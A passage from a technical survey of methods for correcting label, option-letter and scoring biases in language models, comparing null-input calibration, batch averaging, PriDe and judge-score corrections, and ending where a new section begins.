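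A model may also have several offsets that take different null inputs to detect. *Zero-MELO* (2026), which concerns recognising small gestures in images, uses both a blank image and a reference closer to the real image. The blank reveals a preference for certain labels whatever the image, and the closer reference reveals a further preference caused by the image's general appearance. These preferences overlapped only partly, and their importance varied between gestures. Subtracting the response to the blank fixed 85.1% of the errors on crossed fingers but 41.9% of those on touching the face. These figures cover only inputs the model had got wrong, so they exclude any new errors on inputs it had got right.

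A null input that resembles the query more closely does not always work better. In the 45 collapsed cases that Guo and Yuan studied, measuring a separate reference for each query restored balance in only 4, fewer than fixed strings did. A single offset shared by all queries would have been enough, and a reference that varies between queries adds error to such a correction. A separate reference for each query may still be worthwhile when the bias depends on the input.

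Fei and colleagues illustrate domain-label bias with a model that reads medical descriptions and answers "sick" or "healthy". Most medical descriptions are about people who are ill, so their ordinary vocabulary pushes the model towards "sick". Random words from the descriptions would capture this bias, which random English words would miss. But a random sample from the descriptions will also include words like "fever" and "tumour", which are evidence about particular patients.

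To see what that does, suppose that medical vocabulary adds 1 to the log-odds of "sick" in every record. Suppose also that the evidence adds 2 on average if the patient is sick and subtracts 2 if the patient is healthy, and that it builds up evenly, word by word. The average sick patient's record then has log-odds of 3 and the average healthy patient's has −1. The reference response depends on whose records supplied the words:

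| | Half the patients are sick | 90% are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Reference response | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Average sick patient, corrected | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Average healthy patient, corrected | −2.0 | −3.6 |

In the balanced population, the evidence in the random words cancels out, so the correction removes only the 1 that comes from vocabulary. In the other population, it also removes 1.6 of real evidence, so a sick patient whose record is only slightly less clear than average gets the label "healthy". This extra subtraction is in the wrong direction, because a base rate of 9 to 1 would justify adding 2.2 to the log-odds of "sick".

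Real texts should leak less than this, since some of their evidence depends on word order. For example, "No sign of a tumour" loses its meaning when shuffled. But the leak could be serious on tasks where single words reveal the answer and one class is much more common.

A user with a few labelled records can reduce this problem by drawing half the random words from records of sick patients and half from records of healthy ones. This restores the first column of the table, and the user can then add the true base rate as a separate step. Without any labels, the user can classify the same records twice, once with random English words as the null and once with words from the records. If a patient's label changes, the diagnosis depends on the choice of null, and a person should look at that record.

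## Using the average over real inputs as the reference

Batch calibration removes the need to find an empty input. It averages the model's answers over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs and uses that average as the reference response. If half the reviews in a batch are positive and half negative, most of the evidence in them should cancel, leaving the model's own bias.

### How batch calibration works

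For a batch of M inputs, Zhou and colleagues compute a reference for each label and subtract it from that label's score:

reference(label) = (1/M) × Σ log p(label | input i)

corrected score(label) = log p(label | input) − reference(label)

With two labels, this is the same as subtracting the batch's average log-odds. Suppose four reviews have log-odds of 2.5, 1.9, 0.7 and 0.1, so the uncorrected model labels all four Positive. Subtracting their average, 1.3, gives 1.2, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.2, which makes two reviews Positive and two Negative. The correction needs no extra runs of the model, because the user has to run the real inputs anyway.

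A few very confident answers can move the cut-off a long way if the user averages log-probabilities, as Zhou and colleagues did in their experiments. They have less effect if the user averages probabilities and then takes the logarithm. For example, if three reviews get probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.999 for Positive, the first method puts the cut-off at 0.91 and the second puts it at 0.67. A fourth review at 0.8 would be Negative under the first method and Positive under the second.

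The method works best when all the inputs are available at the start. If they arrive gradually, Zhou and colleagues suggest a running average. After n batches, the next one updates the reference like this:

new reference = n/(n+1) × old reference + 1/(n+1) × average of the latest batch

Every batch counts equally, so the reference stabilizes over time. On PaLM 2-S, about 10 unlabelled inputs were enough for good results. But in a balanced population, about one in nine random batches of ten has at least eight inputs from the same class, so the first few labels could be unreliable. The same review can also get different labels early and late in the process.

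A running average also adapts slowly if the population changes. After 100 batches, the next batch moves the reference only about 1% of the way towards its own average. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) describes a similar limitation in methods that use unlabelled data to correct for changed base rates. These methods typically assume that a batch is available, and do not handle inputs that arrive one at a time while the base rate keeps changing.

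### When the evidence does not cancel

With two labels, the batch average puts the cut-off at:

cut-off = share of positives × their average log-odds + share of negatives × their average log-odds

In a balanced batch, the cut-off is halfway between the two classes' averages, which is sensible. If 90% of the batch is positive, the cut-off is nine tenths of the way from the negative average to the positive one, which puts many ordinary positive reviews below it.

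Take a model with no label bias at all and a batch of nine positive reviews and one negative:

| | Log-odds before | Log-odds after subtracting the average, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Four weaker positive reviews | 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | −1.0, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 |
| Five stronger positive reviews | 2.0, 2.2, 2.6, 2.9, 3.2 | 0.5, 0.7, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 |
| One negative review | −2.0 | −3.5 |

The uncorrected model labels all ten reviews correctly. The correction changes the labels of four positive reviews to Negative, so accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. The 1.5 it subtracted was all signal. If the model had answered a null input evenly, subtracting that response would have changed no labels.

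Batch calibration does well on the third of the five conditions, since its reference comes from texts with the same length, style and vocabulary as the ones it corrects, but it does badly on the first, because the reference contains the quantity the user wants to measure. A user who knows that 90% of the reviews are positive could avoid this problem by setting the cut-off so that 90% of the batch is labelled Positive.

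### Results on 13 tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2 with one worked example per class in the prompt. They took the average over the whole test set, so the batch had exactly the same mix of classes as the test. These are accuracies, averaged over five sets of examples:

| | No correction | Null strings | Task's own words | Batch average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, mean of 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |
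| PaLM 2-L, mean of 13 tasks | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |
| PaLM 2-S, CB | 45.7% | 29.6% | 65.7% | 78.2% |
| PaLM 2-S, MRPC | 66.4% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| PaLM 2-L, MRPC | 73.2% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 70.4% |
| PaLM 2-S, QQP | 63.9% | 65.6% | 53.9% | 71.5% |
| PaLM 2-L, QQP | 82.6% | 81.2% | 78.3% | 79.6% |

On the smaller model, the batch average did not lower accuracy on any of the 13 tasks, and it raised accuracy slightly on QNLI, where the null strings had failed. On the larger model, it lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, and by 3.0 on QQP. Accuracy also fell by 1.6 points on COPA, but that test has only 100 questions.

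Without examples in the prompt, the gains were much smaller. PaLM 2-S's average rose from 63.0% to 64.1% in a single run, and accuracy fell on MRPC, QQP, BoolQ and CB. On CB it fell from 85.7% to 67.9%, a difference of only ten of the 56 test inputs.

Class imbalance may well explain the drop in accuracy on MRPC and QQP. About 68% of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, and about 63% of QQP's pairs are not duplicates. We can roughly estimate the effect by assuming that the log-odds in each class follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the uncorrected model already uses the best possible cut-off. Moving the cut-off to the batch average would then lower accuracy on QQP from 82.6% to 79.3%, close to the actual 79.6%. For MRPC, the same calculation predicts a fall from 73.2% to 66.0%. The actual fall was smaller, so the uncorrected cut-off there was probably not the best one.

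So imbalance is large enough to explain both losses, though this doesn't prove that it caused them. Imbalance doesn't always lead to a loss, since the batch average improved PaLM 2-S on the same two datasets. That model started much further from a good cut-off, at 63.9% on QQP, so removing its bias helped more than the accompanying loss of signal hurt.

Two other results point to imbalance. Prototypical calibration, an earlier method, uses the same unlabelled inputs but fits a separate cluster to each class, and the clusters can have different sizes. It beat the batch average on PaLM 2-L for both MRPC (75.4%) and QQP (81.4%). However, it was too unstable to recommend generally, because it needed over 500 inputs to settle and lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy on BoolQ from 90.0% to 64.4%. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* tested the batch average on two Qwen2.5 models and eight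 datasets. It lowered accuracy only on MRPC, by 0.6 points on one model and 0.4 on the other.

### Adjusting the strength

When some labelled data are available, Zhou and colleagues multiply the reference by a correction strength before subtracting it. They try values between −5 and 5 and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on the labelled data (256 examples for a task with two labels).

This raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.3% on MRPC, from 75.0% to 83.9% on CB and from 70.3% to 72.3% on QQP. It lowered accuracy by one to two points on four entailment datasets, and the average over all 13 tasks rose by only one point, to 75.3%.

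With two labels, the batch average hardly matters once the strength is fitted. The cut-off is the strength times the average, so trying many strengths amounts to trying many cut-offs and choosing the one that works best on labelled data. The gain on MRPC is therefore evidence that full subtraction put the cut-off in the wrong place, and that labelled data can be used to find a better one. With three or more labels, the average still matters because it sets the size of each label's correction relative to the others.

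### Forty-five collapsed classifiers

Guo and Yuan's study of label collapse compares reference points most directly. On a balanced two-label test, a model that has collapsed onto one label scores about 50%, the same as random guessing, so accuracy alone can't reveal the collapse.

They look at the log-odds instead. Across 1,502 conditions, they predicted collapse whenever the log-odds were more than 3 from zero, which is odds of more than about 20 to 1 for one answer. The warning was right 92.5% of the time and caught 84.7% of the collapses. It could also go off for a model that works well if one answer really is far more common in the population.

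For the comparison of corrections, they used prompts with eight examples, four of each label. Two of the five models write from left to right, as GPT-3 does. The other three are diffusion language models, which start from a masked answer and fill it in over several steps. Of 86 combinations of model and label words, 45 had collapsed, meaning that at least 80% of the answers were the same. Guo and Yuan then subtracted different reference responses from the same log-odds and counted how often this brought the share of each label back between 20% and 80%:

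| Reference response | Balance restored, of 45 |
|---|---|
| Three null strings | 16 |
| Random words from the task | 16 |
| Other null prompts | 16 |
| The same query without the examples | 4 |
| Average over the batch | 45 |

The null strings and the null prompts fixed the same 16 cases, and the random words differed in only one case. So when the null strings failed, other empty inputs almost always failed too. The null strings also unbalanced 2 of the 41 healthy cases, and removing the examples unbalanced 5.

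Subtracting the average from a set of numbers always leaves some above zero and some below, unless they are all equal, so the batch average was almost certain to restore some balance. Its perfect score is therefore less impressive than it looks. A better test is whether the labels became correct, and they did in 36 of the 45 cases, 25 of which reached an accuracy of at least 89%. In the other nine, the log-odds contained no usable information about the query, so the correction only replaced one constant answer with a balanced set of guesses.

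The test sets also favoured the batch average, because every set of 200 queries was balanced. Guo and Yuan see the batch average more as a way to locate the bias than as a fix to deploy, because it requires access to the test batch.

Two further tests showed the same pattern. In the first, which used three new pairs of label words, the batch average restored balance in all 298 collapsed conditions and brought accuracy to at least 70% in 207 of them, without harming the healthy conditions. The second test used four labels on AG News, where the four topics are equally common. The batch average repaired 824 of 894 collapsed conditions (92%), and the null strings repaired 49 (5%).

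All these results concern scores read from a single run. Guo and Yuan also applied the null-string correction at every step while the diffusion models generated their answers. This repaired only 4 of 96 conditions, though many of the 96 had not collapsed without the correction.

### Prior share

Guo and Yuan explain the null strings' failures with a quantity they call the prior share:

prior share = | log-odds on the null strings | / | average log-odds on real queries |

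It measures how much of the model's lean on real queries already appears on the null strings. Suppose that a model's log-odds range from 4 to 8 over a set of real queries, with an average of 6. Whether a null input can fix this depends on how much of the 6 it captures:

| | Prior share 0.5 | Prior share 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds on the null strings | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Real queries after subtraction | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.4 to 2.6 |
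| Resulting labels | All the same | Both labels |

With a share of 0.5, the remaining lean is still bigger than the differences between queries, so every query gets the same label as before. At 0.9, the lean is small enough for those differences to affect the labels.

Among the 38 most severe collapses, where at least 95% of answers were the same, correcting with the null strings repaired none of the 18 with a prior share below 0.55 and four of the five with a share of 0.8 or more. Results in between were mixed. In all 38, responses to the null strings favoured the same label as responses to the real queries, but they underestimated the size of the bias.

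The share depends on both the model and the label words. With the labels "circle" and "square", Llama-3 had a share of 0.95, and subtracting the null response reduced its "circle" answers from 100% to 49%. LLaDA-Base, one of the diffusion models, had a share of 0.69, and its "circle" answers stayed at 100%.

Adding examples to the prompt can also undo the correction. With the labels "positive" and "negative", subtracting the response to null strings kept LLaDA-Base's answers nearly balanced with up to 16 examples, but with 24 the model answered "positive" every time. Guo and Yuan attribute this to bias added by the examples, which grew larger than the amount subtracted.

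A correction strength above 1 could compensate for a low prior share. With a share of 0.5, for example, doubling the null response would remove the whole lean. But computing the share requires the average over real queries, and anyone who has that average can subtract it directly. The prior share is therefore more useful for explaining why a null correction failed than for fixing it. It also has the same weakness as the batch average, because in a lopsided population part of the lean on real queries is signal, which the null response should not include.

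### Whether one constant is enough

The methods so far subtract the same amount from every input's score. That can't be exactly right when the prompt changes from one input to the next, as in systems that pick the most relevant worked examples for each query.

*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* proposes a correction for such systems. Just before the model reads the correct label in each worked example, it assigns a probability to every label. The paper defines the example's "surprise" as −log p(correct label), so surprise is greater when the correct label was less probable. In tests on four datasets, more surprising examples moved the model's later answers further towards their own label, whether positive or negative.

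The method collects these log-probabilities for all the examples in a prompt and passes them to a small neural network, which outputs an adjustment for each label. Training that network takes labelled data, but correcting a new query needs no extra runs of the language model, which already processes the examples to answer the query.

The main test used eight datasets, with three examples chosen for each query by the words they shared with it. These are the average accuracies:

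| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Null strings, measured for each prompt | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| One batch average for all prompts | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| A separate batch average for each prompt | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| One correction fitted to labelled data | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Surprise Calibration | 78.7% | 81.0% |

A single batch average did surprisingly well, given that every query had its own prompt. Measuring a separate average for each prompt multiplied the number of runs and brought no overall gain. It helped a lot on some datasets and hurt on others. With the 3B model, it scored 6.7 points higher than the single average on MNLI and 9.7 points lower on a set of YouTube comments.

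Surprise Calibration had the best average on both models, but it used labelled data, which the batch average did not. The fairest comparison is with the single correction fitted to labelled data, which Surprise Calibration beat by 1.9 and 1.3 points. Those modest differences are roughly the gain from adapting to each prompt here.

The study also found that the models tended to be biased against the most recent label, the reverse of GPT-3's recency bias. Guo and Yuan saw the same reversal in several of their models when the labels alternated. A correction rule based on the order of the examples would therefore worsen the bias in some newer models.

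An offset can also depend on the text of the input. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied how harmless changes to a prompt, such as typing errors or a different layout, shift a model's scores. Their zero point is the model's response to the clean version of the same prompt, so they correct for the effect of the changes and not for label bias in general. But they did compare a constant offset with one that varies:

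constant: corrected score = score − b

input-dependent: corrected score = score − (w · features of the input + β)

They find w and β by regression on pairs of clean and altered prompts, without needing the correct answers. On one two-label task, they looked for a constant that improved both accuracy and stability for each pairing of three models with two kinds of alteration, and found one in only two of the six cases. The input-dependent offset raised accuracy on altered prompts in five of the six, by 5 to 17 points.

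However, the more flexible correction lowered accuracy on clean prompts in all six cases, by 1 to 13 points. A regression that can use any feature of the input can also remove features that the model needs for the right answer. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues propose a penalty that limits how much the correction changes clean prompts, and with some settings of the penalty, accuracy no longer dropped. Unlike a constant offset, an input-dependent offset can also change which of two reviews looks more positive.

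Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, report a case where neither null strings nor the batch average helped. They asked Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault, which half of them did. The two models, four log sources and three kinds of prompt gave 24 configurations. They counted a configuration as lopsided if the model reported a fault in more than 85% or fewer than 15% of the extracts.

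| Lopsided configurations | No correction | Null strings | Batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples (of 8) | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Two fixed examples (of 8) | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Three similar past cases (of 8) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total (of 24) | 11 | 10 | 12 |

The result for the batch average is odd, since the data were balanced and subtracting an average usually restores balance. A few extreme scores can prevent this. If nine extracts have log-odds near 3 and a tenth has −7, the average is 2, and nine of the ten still come out as faults. Subtracting the median, the middle value, would split them evenly. The way Patel and colleagues computed the average could also be the cause, but they do not give the formula. They measured only how balanced the corrected answers were, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either correction made the answers more accurate.

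Looking up three similar past cases, with their correct labels, for each new extract did help. Patel and colleagues point out that this gives the model information about the particular query, which no fixed correction can supply. In a separate test based on the models' written answers, adding these examples raised F1 scores on one source, the logs of a supercomputer called BGL, from at most 0.73 to at least 0.92.

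Their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show why the choice of inputs to average matters. Without examples, the model reported faults in 51.8% of all extracts, close to the true rate of one half. But it reported them in 92.0% of the extracts from BGL and only 11.3% of those from HDFS, a file system spread over many computers. An average over all the logs could have been near zero and corrected almost nothing, so a user with several sources of text should compute a separate average for each.

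## Correcting preferences for option letters and scores

In a multiple-choice question, the letters A to D have no meaning apart from the options assigned to them. If a model picks an option at A but rejects the same option at D, the letter or the position must have caused the change. Shuffling the options therefore reveals the bias without a null input. If the shuffling places each option at each letter equally often, a model that judges only by content will pick every letter equally often, so an even split is the correct target.

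Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three sets of questions, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. On 1,000 MMLU questions with right answers split equally among the letters, the 30-billion-parameter Llama model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on MMLU was 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% when every right answer was at A, and 41.2% when every right answer was at D. GPT-3.5 preferred C, and telling it that the options had been shuffled did not help.

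Most of GPT-3.5's bias came from the letters rather than the order of the options. Zheng and colleagues measured how much its accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 when they scrambled the letters so that B might label the first option, and 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its choice. Removing the letters is not a general fix, because considerable bias remained in some other models, and most models became less accurate without the letters when the prompt had no examples.

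### Separating the letter from the option

Zheng and colleagues call their correction PriDe, for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that a letter's log-probability is a sum:

log p(letter) = preference for the letter + belief in the option shown there + constant

Suppose a question has two options, heat and light. When heat is option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.9, or log-odds of 2.20. When the options are swapped, it gives A a probability of 0.6, or log-odds of 0.41. The model's preference for the letter A raises both log-odds, while its preference for heat raises the first and lowers the second. The preference for A is therefore the average of the two log-odds, 1.30, and the preference for heat is half their difference, 0.90.

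With four options there are 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put every option at every letter once. The procedure needs no right answers:

1. Pick 5% of the questions at random and ask each one in all four rotations.
2. For each of these questions, average each letter's log-probability over the four runs. The beliefs in the options contribute the same total to every letter, so only the letter preference differs.
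3. Turn these averages into probabilities with softmax, then average them over the questions.
4. Ask each remaining question once and divide each letter's probability by the result of step 3.

For the questions in step 1, the answer is the option with the highest average probability over the four rotations. The whole procedure takes 1.15 times as many runs as asking everything once, against 4 times for rotating every question. These are the average gains in accuracy over the 20 models, with no examples in the prompt:

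| | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (science) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% of questions rotated | +1.2 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| PriDe, 40% rotated | +2.6 | +2.9 | +4.0 |
| Every question rotated | +4.9 | +5.7 | +7.9 |

Much of the gain in the second row comes from the rotated questions. On MMLU, a 4.9-point gain on 40% of the questions would add about 2.0 points to the total, leaving 0.6 points from the other 60%, or a gain of about one point on those questions. So dividing by the letter preference adds only about one point of accuracy, however many questions are used to estimate that preference.

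The division had a larger effect on the balance between letters. On ARC-Challenge, PriDe with 5% of questions rotated reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across letters by 5.6 points, compared with 8.6 for rotating everything. It changed only 4.0% of GPT-3.5's MMLU answers, and 41% of those changes corrected an error while 35% introduced one. OpenAI's interface did not give probabilities for GPT-3.5, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers, which shows that the method can be used with a closed model.

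### Questions that still change their answer

These are old models, but a much newer test points the same way. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, ran 41 open models on up to 12 benchmarks and asked every question in every rotation. If a model sticks to one option throughout, its answers land once on each letter. Only questions whose answer changes, which they call flips, can make the letter counts uneven. This gives an exact identity:

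unevenness of all answers = share of questions that flip × unevenness of the answers to those questions

Two models can therefore look equally biased for different reasons. Suppose one flips on 40% of questions and picks A on 30% of those, while another flips on 10% and picks A on 45% of those. If each picks A on 25% of the remaining questions, both pick A 27% of the time overall.

PriDe reduces the unevenness among flips but hardly changes how many there are. Ok and colleagues compared it with asking each question in one order and in the reverse order, then multiplying each option's two probabilities. The table covers tests with at least three options:

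| | No correction | PriDe | Order and its reverse | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best and worst letter for the right answer, in points of accuracy | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the rotation | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy, in points | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation, in points | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

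PriDe alone would be of little help to someone comparing models on a leaderboard, since it did not change the share of unstable rankings. Reversing the order reduced that share but required twice as many runs, and the last row shows that many of the newly stable answers were wrong.

Reversal and PriDe also cancel different preferences. Reversal swaps the options at A and D and those at B and C, so it cancels a preference for A over D. It doesn't cancel a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones, because an option at an outer letter moves to the other outer letter. PriDe can remove either kind, which is why combining the two methods narrows the gap further.

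One of their examples helps explain why flips survive a constant correction. Asked what kind of energy a radiator gives off, Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations, although "heat" was at A in only one. "Heat" scored 0.44 against 0.56 for the option at A when it was at B or C, and 0.32 against 0.68 when it was at D. Fixing the B and C cases requires removing a preference for A of at least 1.3 to 1, and fixing the D case requires removing one of at least 2.1 to 1. A correction based on the average preference over other questions may be too weak to fix this one, or strong enough to overturn a right answer elsewhere.

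Ok and colleagues also ran a control in which they divided by the same estimated preferences but assigned them to the wrong letters. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points instead of rising by 0.5, and the answers became more uneven. So PriDe's small benefit does come from measuring the right offset.

### Answers that cannot trade places

"Yes" and "No" have meanings, so they can't be rotated the way options can. *RBCorr* instead uses a set of 100 questions for which each answer is correct equally often. It averages each answer's log-probability over the set and subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability in every new response. This is batch calibration with a guaranteed even mix of correct answers, but it requires knowing the right answers to the 100 questions.

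Tests of the method covered 12 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy improved most where the bias was large. On simple yes/no questions about short texts, the method raised the accuracy of the base Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%, while correcting with null strings raised it to 70.8%. On four groups of MMLU questions, the same model's accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.2 points, because its letter preferences were already mild.

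Null strings lowered the base model's scores by 9.5 to 14 points on those exam questions but raised them by 6.6 to 11.8 points on the four yes/no sets. The instruction-tuned version lost only 0.3 to 1.7 points on the exams.

Subtracting the response to null strings overcorrected the model's letter preference. Before the correction, 12.5% of the base model's humanities answers would have had to move to another letter to make all four equally common. Afterwards, 53.4% would have had to move. A likely reason is that the letter B is meaningless without options to refer to, whereas "Yes" and "No" are still possible replies to "N/A". Without options, the model has little to go on except the two worked examples in the prompt, whose answers were C and B. Its letter preference is much weaker when it sees real options, so the response to a null string is a poor measure of the preference that needs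 correcting.

Few of these corrections kept most of their benefit in a new setting, but the success rates of 10% to 22% given earlier are somewhat too pessimistic. They count every pairing, including those with exam questions on which even a correction computed for that setting gains almost nothing, so chance decides whether a reused one succeeds. The average effect is more informative. Reusing a correction from another dataset raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, while reusing one from another model or prompt changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points and slightly increased the bias.

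Zheng and colleagues had more success applying letter preferences measured on one exam subject to another, with the model and prompt format unchanged. The bias still shrank, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. They advise measuring again when the material changes. This takes only 100 labelled questions or 15% more runs, so there is little reason to reuse an old correction.

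### Why an empty answer is no null for a judge

Developers also use language models as judges to grade text written by people or other models. A judge that picks the better of two answers is effectively answering a two-option question, so the developer can swap the answers and compare the results. This doesn't work for a judge that scores a single answer from 0 to 4, because each score has a fixed meaning and can't be swapped with another.

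Models used as judges give some scores disproportionately often. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four small models grade translations on a scale from 0 to 9. After instruction tuning, the scores bunched around 8 for most language pairs, although the spread of human scores differed from pair to pair. Before instruction tuning, the same models used more of the scale but usually agreed less with human graders.

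Contextual calibration would look for such a preference by giving the judge an empty answer. The trouble is that an empty answer deserves a low score. One typical grading prompt reserves 0 for a response that is irrelevant or fails to address the question, which describes "N/A" perfectly. A good judge will be nearly certain of the 0, and dividing by that certainty makes 0 almost impossible to award. Here is an invented example:

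| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Poor answer | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Poor answer, corrected | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.34 |
| Good answer | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.26 |
| Good answer, corrected | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.29 |

The poor answer's score rises by more than a point and the good answer's hardly rises, though the judge had scored both correctly. A judge that rates how similar two sentences are has the opposite problem, because two sentences that both read "N/A" are identical and deserve the top score.

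An even split is also the wrong target, since a good chatbot earns mostly high scores. Sato and colleagues aimed instead for the distribution of human scores. They weighted each score by how often people gave it divided by how often the judge did, which is the base-rate formula applied to scores. This works on sampled scores, so it doesn't need the judge's probabilities. It reduced the bunching in six of eight tests. But matching the distribution of human scores doesn't ensure that the right texts get the high ones, and agreement with human graders rose in only four tests and fell in the other four.

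Changing the scale in the prompt was more promising. When one judge graded English grammar corrections, its correlation with human scores was 0.25 on a 0–9 scale and 0.33 on a 1–5 scale. The best scale differed between models and tasks, so choosing one requires some human scores to compare against.

### Asking the judge for random numbers

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, ask the judge for a random number on the same scale instead of having it score an empty answer. The judge then has no text to evaluate, and by definition it should choose each score equally often, so the method meets two of the five conditions that an empty answer fails.

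They word the request in ten ways and average the probability of each number. For every score y on a scale with K possible scores, they then adjust the judge's logit:

corrected logit(y) = logit(y) + λ × ( log(1/K) − log p_random(y) )

The correction strength λ, which lies between 0.1 and 1, is chosen using examples with human scores. A second version puts the grading instructions before the request for a random number, in case the judge's bias depends on the task. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their corrected probabilities.

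Correcting the probabilities of the possible scores can change how answers rank, whereas subtracting half a point from every final score cannot. Suppose a judge gives one answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08 for the scores 2, 3 and 4, and gives another answer 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. Their average scores are 3.06 and 3.10. Dividing each answer's probability of a 3 by nine, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, changes the averages to 3.30 and 3.18, so the first answer now ranks higher. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the judge was biased toward 3.

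Asato and colleagues tested five judges of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100, so that 100 would be perfect agreement:

| Task | No correction | Null strings | Random numbers | Random numbers with grading instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 61.9 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 56.3 | 62.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |
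| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 13.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |

The gain on sentence similarity comes mostly from one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 7.5 without correction to 47.0 with the task-specific version. The other four judges averaged 75.5 without correction, 77.3 with null strings and 77.6 with the task-specific version. The lead of 0.3 over null strings is small, and the random-number method had the advantage of a correction strength tuned on human scores.

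Null strings worked better here than expected from the argument about empty answers. One reason may be that rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. In the invented example, the poor answer still ranks below the good one after gaining a point. On chatbot answers, null strings improved the average ranking but raised the average squared error relative to human scores from 1.75 to 1.87.

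The random-number method assumes that a judge prefers the same numbers when picking at random as when grading, but the results give good reason to doubt this. Adding the grading instructions considerably changed which numbers the judges picked most often, and for two judges so did changing the scale from 0–5 to 1–5. If the preference were a fixed offset, neither change should affect it much.

The assumption failed in the chatbot task. Four of the five judges gave most answers a 3, while the most common human score was 4. But the judges rarely chose 3 when asked for a random number, so the method raised the probability of 3 even further. Asato and colleagues attribute the poor result to this mismatch, which they blame on the models' limited ability. The mismatch also means that the excess of 3s arises only when the judge has something to grade, so no request for a random number could have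 measured it.

### Biases that depend on the text

Some biases appear only when a particular cue is in the text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, gave seven judges the same answers with and without cues that should not affect the grade. These are the changes in Llama 3.1 8B's scores, on a scale of 1 to 10:

| Cue | Average change | Range over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
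| Most reviewers found the answer unhelpful | −1.56 | −2.46 to −1.03 |
| Most reviewers found the answer helpful | −0.46 | −0.78 to −0.18 |
| The author belongs to a disliked group | −0.94 | −2.03 to −0.55 |
| An unfavourable tone | −0.07 | −0.11 to −0.04 |
| The answer has been carefully revised | +0.78 | +0.41 to +1.15 |

No constant can remove these effects. If the user subtracts the same amount b from every score, it cancels when the two versions of an answer are compared:

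(score with cue − b) − (score without cue − b) = score with cue − score without cue

A separate constant for each cue would do better, but the ranges show that a cue's effect varies with the material. The note about unhappy reviewers lowered scores more than twice as much on commonsense questions as on medical ones. Even a note about satisfied reviewers lowered scores, so it isn't safe to guess the direction of an effect either. These biases were smaller in stronger judges. Unfavourable cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B.

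Xu and colleagues also looked at the activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, inside three of the judges. A cue shifts the activations in a direction that depends on the kind of cue, and describing the shifts for each kind takes three to five separate directions. Subtracting the matching direction brought the scores of biased inputs back close to normal. Subtracting the direction for a different kind of cue had less than half the effect, so there is no single internal offset to remove. They did this to test what causes the bias and do not propose it as a correction.

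A simpler remedy for cues that are separate from the answer, such as claims about reviewers or the author, is to delete them before the judge reads the text. Tone and length are part of the writing and harder to delete, but the activations may help to identify suspect scores. On three benchmarks that Xu and colleagues had kept out of training, a simple predictor ranked a score lowered by a cue as more suspect than a fair one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that saw only the text. A user could send the flagged answers to a human grader.

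## Subtracting a reference pass while text is generated

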